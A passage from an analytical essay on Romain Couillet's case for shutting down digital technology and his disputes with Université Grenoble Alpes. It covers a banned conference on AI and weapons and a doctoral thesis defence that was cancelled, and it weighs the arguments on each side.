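Girard, Rio and Couillet admit that the speed of digital growth makes a fall in hardware production "unlikely". The ratchet effect explains well why small reforms fail, but it is an even greater obstacle to closure, which requires people to give up far more at once. When Couillet told a faculty director that society must soon give up digital technology, the director answered that its end was 500 or 1,000 years away. In *Éléphants numériques et tours d’ivoire* (2026), Couillet replies that digital technology will not last 500 years, though neither of them had much evidence for a date.

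Closure would be technically easier than it sounds. Girard and colleagues note that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC is the leading producer of those chips. A few governments could therefore stop their production worldwide, but a closure in Grenoble alone would mostly move the work elsewhere.

Others want to change who controls AI. Alombert (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, asks whether people could produce AI collectively to escape private companies that run it opaquely. Viseur gives the example of LUCIE, a French language model whose developers trained it on a public supercomputer and published the data, the code and the model itself. LUCIE addresses Couillet's complaint about profit-seeking companies better than the one about energy. Its training took about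 550,000 chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is up to 385,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly a third of the energy used to train GPT-3, even though LUCIE is much smaller than today's best models.

Closure is also not clearly fairer than regulation. It would benefit miners, factory workers and people who live with the pollution, all of whom have little say in how the industry grows. But patients would lose out, since Girard and colleagues credit digital technology with helping to extend lives and prevent early deaths. Regulators could protect medical uses while restricting surveillance, weapons or wasteful products. Couillet's best answer is that promises of green and ethical AI have so far accompanied growth instead of limiting it, but this is a stronger argument against voluntary promises than against binding limits. The 2025 review cannot settle the question, because Girard and colleagues excluded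 articles that accepted economic growth or the current digital model. *Lisez la thèse !* contains no plan for who would order the closures, which services would go first or how hospitals would manage without them.

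## The disputes with his university

Couillet's disputes with UGA began with satirical columns and posters. By June 2026 they also involved one of his doctoral students, Achille Baucher, who lost the chance to defend his thesis officially. Most of the details come from Couillet's own essays, in which he quotes private conversations and mocks his opponents.

### The Inria article and the internship

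The first dispute followed *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l’INRIA*, the column about the app that tells people to close their shutters. Couillet dismissed two other winners of the same competition as nursery-school greenwashing and condescension towards disabled people. He also accused Inria of becoming a factory for start-ups and put their failure rate at 85%. Of 74 companies founded between 2010 and 2019, he counted 31 that had closed or were in receivership, 16 that were not viable, 16 that did not publish their figures and 11 that were viable. He reached 85% by treating the companies with unpublished figures as failures. Counting only the 47 known failures gives 64%.

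According to *Éléphants numériques et tours d’ivoire*, Inria's management disliked the article and had him removed from the POLARIS team after an unpleasant meeting with its leader. He says people objected to how he wrote the article, but nobody disputed its content. He kept his professorship at UGA.

His own column shows that Inria accepted some criticism of digital technology. Two of its 23 Grenoble teams, STEEP and ADN (short for Anthropocene, degrowth and digital technology), worked openly on the subject. Couillet thought these teams made the institute look green without changing its strategy. If his account is right, Inria would fund criticism presented as research but not tolerate ridicule from a member of one of its teams.

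A few weeks later he advertised an internship for master's students in computer science. Its title, "deeds, not words", was a slogan of the British suffragettes, and its subject was practical ways to oppose the "technoworld". Interns would study the history of resistance to technology and connect it with current events, including the burning of 5G masts, cyberattacks and local campaigns against the chip industry. He received seven applications. Then the management of the computer science faculty called him in and said that many colleagues were worried.

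As Couillet tells it, the managers objected that the subject was not computer science and matched none of the faculty's courses. He answered that he taught exactly this subject for 36 hours to 30 students, who all liked it. The director replied that popularity proved nothing, since millions of people had bought a record by the pop singer Sheila and nobody had bought one by Georges Brassens, a songwriter whom critics admire. He said the faculty owed its students a computer science education that the institution recognised.

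The director was right that popularity does not define a discipline, but he did not answer Couillet's other point that the faculty already had the subject on its timetable. The attacks on infrastructure are a better reason for concern. Computer scientists routinely study cyberattacks and historians study sabotage, so both topics are legitimate. But a title that promises deeds instead of words leaves it unclear whether the interns would study such attacks or prepare for them, and a faculty that places students has good reason to ask. Couillet does not say whether any of the seven got the internship.

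### The banned conference

Couillet had been in conflict with the university over military research since at least 2025. In *Aux IArmes citoyens !*, he describes how signs appeared on every office door at LIG declaring the laboratory a restricted zone. This French security status protects research relevant to the country's economic interests, conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. He and a colleague replaced their sign with a rainbow poster declaring a zone of open-mindedness, and the laboratory's director told them the official sign was compulsory. Couillet also says that doctoral students who put up an angrier poster were threatened with losing their grants.

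He then helped organise an afternoon of talks on AI and weapons, held in the IMAG building, where much of Grenoble's computer science research takes place. About fifty people came, including researchers from LIG and GIPSA-lab. The speakers were a journalist back from Ukraine, members of a group that monitors French arms exports, and activists who study the local chip industry and its military links. When he tried to book a room again a few weeks later, the university's central administration refused. He was also removed from a mailing list for local AI researchers after using it to share information on these subjects.

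A conference on the links between Grenoble's computer science laboratories and war was planned next, for 22 January 2026. Couillet says that in the week before, the laboratory's managers summoned him repeatedly and shouted at him. One told him that colleagues found his poster aggressive. He asked whether they were less shocked by the work on drone technology that he alleges Verimag, a Grenoble laboratory, had done with Israeli aviation. By his account, a manager also said that everyone would have applauded a conference on "dual-use technologies in computing and war". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military applications.

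At seven in the morning on the day of the conference, less than three hours before it was due to start, the laboratory's director met Couillet on the stairs and handed him an order banning it. UGA's president, Yassine Lakhnech, had signed the order, which named Couillet three times. As Couillet quotes the order, Lakhnech stated that the president had police powers on campus and could ban an event "likely to disturb public order". He also objected that the organisers had invited activist groups with no connection to any scientific approach. Couillet calls the grounds false and insulting.

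Couillet stayed away for fear of the consequences and went running in the hills. The other organisers moved the conference outside, but the university's security staff invited them in because it was raining. About thirty people took part, while around a hundred researchers walked past a banner accusing UGA of censorship.

French law allows a university president to restrict meetings to keep order, but the courts expect a ban to be a last resort. In 1933 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, overturned a mayor's ban on a public lecture because the police could have handled the expected protests. The first ground looks weak by that standard. Couillet reports no trouble at the earlier event, and the security staff evidently did not consider thirty people a danger, although more might have come without the ban.

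The objection to activist groups has more legal support. In 2011 the same court let the École normale supérieure in Paris refuse rooms for a pro-Palestinian campaign, partly to protect the school's intellectual independence. But Couillet's conference dealt with the work of the laboratories in the building, and a member of staff had helped organise it. The university could also have raised its concerns about the speakers during the weeks of preparation, when the organisers still had time to respond.

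### The cancelled defence

Baucher's thesis was on digital de-escalation, and he was due to defend it on 1 June 2026. In France, two reviewers first report on a thesis in writing, and the candidate then defends it in public before a jury. The university cancelled Baucher's defence at the last minute. According to *Lisez la thèse !*, it did so against the unanimous opinion of the jury, the reviewers and the people who had monitored his progress each year.

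Couillet summarises the thesis as an argument that digital technology speeds up the destruction of the world, and that nobody can change its course while still taking part in it. Chapter 7 attacks online courses in research ethics, and chapter 8 rejects the idea of green digital technology. In chapter 9, Baucher goes from office to office in the IMAG building asking people what they do there, and finds researchers who publish for the sake of publishing. Baucher gave an unofficial defence instead of an official one, before about 150 people by Couillet's count. He ended it by calling for the building to close, and the audience applauded.

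Couillet holds several levels of the university responsible for the decision, including the doctoral school, the body that groups UGA's doctoral schools, the president's office and the laboratory's management. In a second essay, *Science sans Bon Sens n’est que mort assurée* (Science without common sense is certain death), he writes that the doctoral school for computer science banned the defence because the thesis did not fit the "canons of techno-science". He opposes the decision and does not quote it, so this is his paraphrase of the institution's position that the text does not meet the standards of a computer science thesis.

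Baucher's supporters see the cancellation as censorship and a breach of academic freedom. In a statement on an earlier, unrelated affair, Lakhnech had written that staff must be able to teach and do research without pressure of any kind, and that academic freedom rests on tolerance and objectivity. The supporters could cite this statement to argue that Baucher was put under pressure, while the university could reply that a text mocking its researchers is neither tolerant nor objective.

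Some of Couillet's critics share his ecological concerns. He mentions a blog post asking why he is no longer a colleague, and attributes it to people who favour degrowth but still revere science. A colleague told him to his face, in coarse terms, that everyone disliked him. By his account, other colleagues complained that the thesis had no references or said they would never have authorised it.

Press reports in June said that the university had taken legal action over possible foreign interference. Couillet writes that Lakhnech raised the possibility in a rage at the media coverage, and jokes that he and Baucher must be Chinese agents. A foreign government can exploit a dispute without the knowledge of the people in it, so the joke doesn't fully answer the suggestion. But the university would need evidence for such a serious suggestion. A cancelled defence, a professor with a newspaper column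 and a call to close a public laboratory are enough to explain French journalists' interest.

### Who may judge a thesis

The university had the legal power to refuse the defence. Under the 2016 ministerial order on French doctorates, the head of the institution authorises the defence on the basis of the reviewers' reports, after consulting the director of the doctoral school. The reviewers only advise. The jury decides whether to award the degree, but only once a defence takes place.

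The same order requires outside jury members to be chosen for their scientific or professional competence in the field concerned, and at least half of the jury to be professors or of equivalent rank, according to a guide to defences from Université de Poitiers (2026). Such people are better placed than a president to judge the quality of a thesis. But approval from experts on the critique of technology would not show that a thesis belongs in computer science, and a doctoral school is responsible for the discipline in which it recommends a degree.

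UGA could have raised this problem earlier, since the head of the institution also appoints the reviewers and the jury, after consulting the doctoral school. If UGA followed the order, it had accepted these people as suitable judges before it set their opinion aside. It could still find a fault they had overlooked, such as plagiarism, but a dispute over the discipline was foreseeable from the subject of the thesis.

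The subject alone is a poor reason for refusal, because computer scientists already do this kind of work. Inria has its two critical teams in Grenoble, and Valentin Girard made a similar case for de-escalation in academic papers co-written with Couillet. In *La science non faite de l'informatique dans l'Anthropocène*, a talk at a French computing conference, Quinton (2026) discussed the threats to conviviality that Illich identified, including environmental damage, radical monopoly and obsolescence. She also asked whether remote work helps the environment if it lets people live further from their jobs. Her slides cite the book and articles she relies on, so listeners can check them.

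The form of the thesis is a more defensible reason for the cancellation. Under the 2016 order, juries assess how new the work is and whether candidates can place it in its scientific context. A text without explicit references or new results is weak on both counts. But the jury should be the one to judge this, since it can question the candidate and refuse the degree if the answers are poor. A public defence would have tested the thesis more fairly than a cancellation and given its supporters much less reason to speak of censorship.

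It is harder to establish whether the doctoral school warned Baucher in time. Couillet quotes colleagues who thought it should have spoken up sooner and others who thought it was only doing its job. Under the rules, a committee meets each doctoral student every year and reports to the school's director. If those reports were favourable, as Couillet says, the school either did not read them closely or changed its mind at the end.

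In *Science sans Bon Sens*, Couillet complains that doctoral schools pass committed researchers such as Baucher from one to the next because their work fits "no theme". This suggests that the question of discipline had come up before June. If so, the school should have settled it at enrolment or at an annual review, and Couillet should have known that a thesis without explicit references was a serious risk. He has a permanent post, while Baucher may leave without a degree after years of work. Colleagues who blame the supervisor have a point, even if they think the university was wrong to cancel the defence. Neither of Couillet's essays reports a new date for the defence or a court ruling.

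### Couillet's defence of the thesis

In *Lisez la thèse !*, dated 20 June 2026, Couillet argues that the quarrel over procedure lets everyone avoid discussing what the thesis contains. He concedes that, by Baucher's own admission, it contains "nothing new", but he thinks the harm done by digital technology is so obvious and urgent that the demand for novelty is a distraction.

This concession gives the university its best argument, because a jury must assess novelty. It may also undervalue the thesis. An inquiry into what several hundred researchers in one building do, and how they justify it, could be original research if Baucher recorded whom he asked and what they answered. Couillet reports only the conclusion that the building is a factory for servile minds, without saying how many people Baucher spoke to or whether any of them gave a good answer.

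He is inconsistent about the references. In a footnote to *Lisez la thèse !* he says that people who complain of missing references cannot have read the text. In the second essay he explains that the thesis is full of allusions to critics of technology such as Jacques Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Günther Anders, but cites none of them. Both statements can be true, but with the second he largely concedes the complaint. Readers who know these authors will recognise the ideas, while others cannot check whether Baucher represents them fairly. This is an odd choice for a supervisor who admires Illich, who objected to specialists keeping knowledge to themselves.

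Couillet defends the mocking tone with Aristotle's theory of rhetoric, in which a speaker persuades through character and emotion as well as reason. He argues that researchers have read reports on the carbon footprint of emails and on deaths from drone strikes, and have carried on as before. Following Anders, he thinks people cannot grasp the scale of what they make, so a text has to shake them even if it puts some of them off. He may be right that another table of emissions would change little, but he offers no evidence that ridicule works better. His own experience is discouraging, since only one colleague came after he and others put up a dozen posters inviting the building's 600 researchers to discuss the effects of screens on children.

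His attack on the scientific method goes much further. He cites the philosopher Simone Weil, who he says praised Hitler's talent for method, and concludes that Nazi propaganda was a model of scientific method. Propaganda can be systematic, but scientists must also test their claims and give up those that fail, and propagandists have every reason to prevent that. His better argument is that the method does not determine which questions are worth asking or why anyone should develop digital technology. That is a good reason to debate the aims of research, but researchers still need careful evidence once they have chosen a question.

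He also answers the objection that authoritarian rulers benefit when people abandon science. He writes that Donald Trump and his allies like science and reject only the fields that produce inconvenient truths, and that money from companies and states already shapes the rest. He describes the influence of power on research fairly, but his answer weakens his case against the method, because scientists used it to find the inconvenient truths he has in mind.

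Couillet proposes common sense in its place, which he links to Spinoza's ideas of reason and the drive to live. He finds it in activists who investigate industry, criticise one another and revise their views, sometimes with more reliable results than journalists or scientists. Much of the scientific method's value comes from criticism and revision, so he is praising activists for practising it. He also lists the hole in the ozone layer among the harms that science caused and then tried to repair. Nobody could have found that hole by common sense, because it took instruments to measure the ozone and chemists to trace the loss to gases that had seemed harmless.
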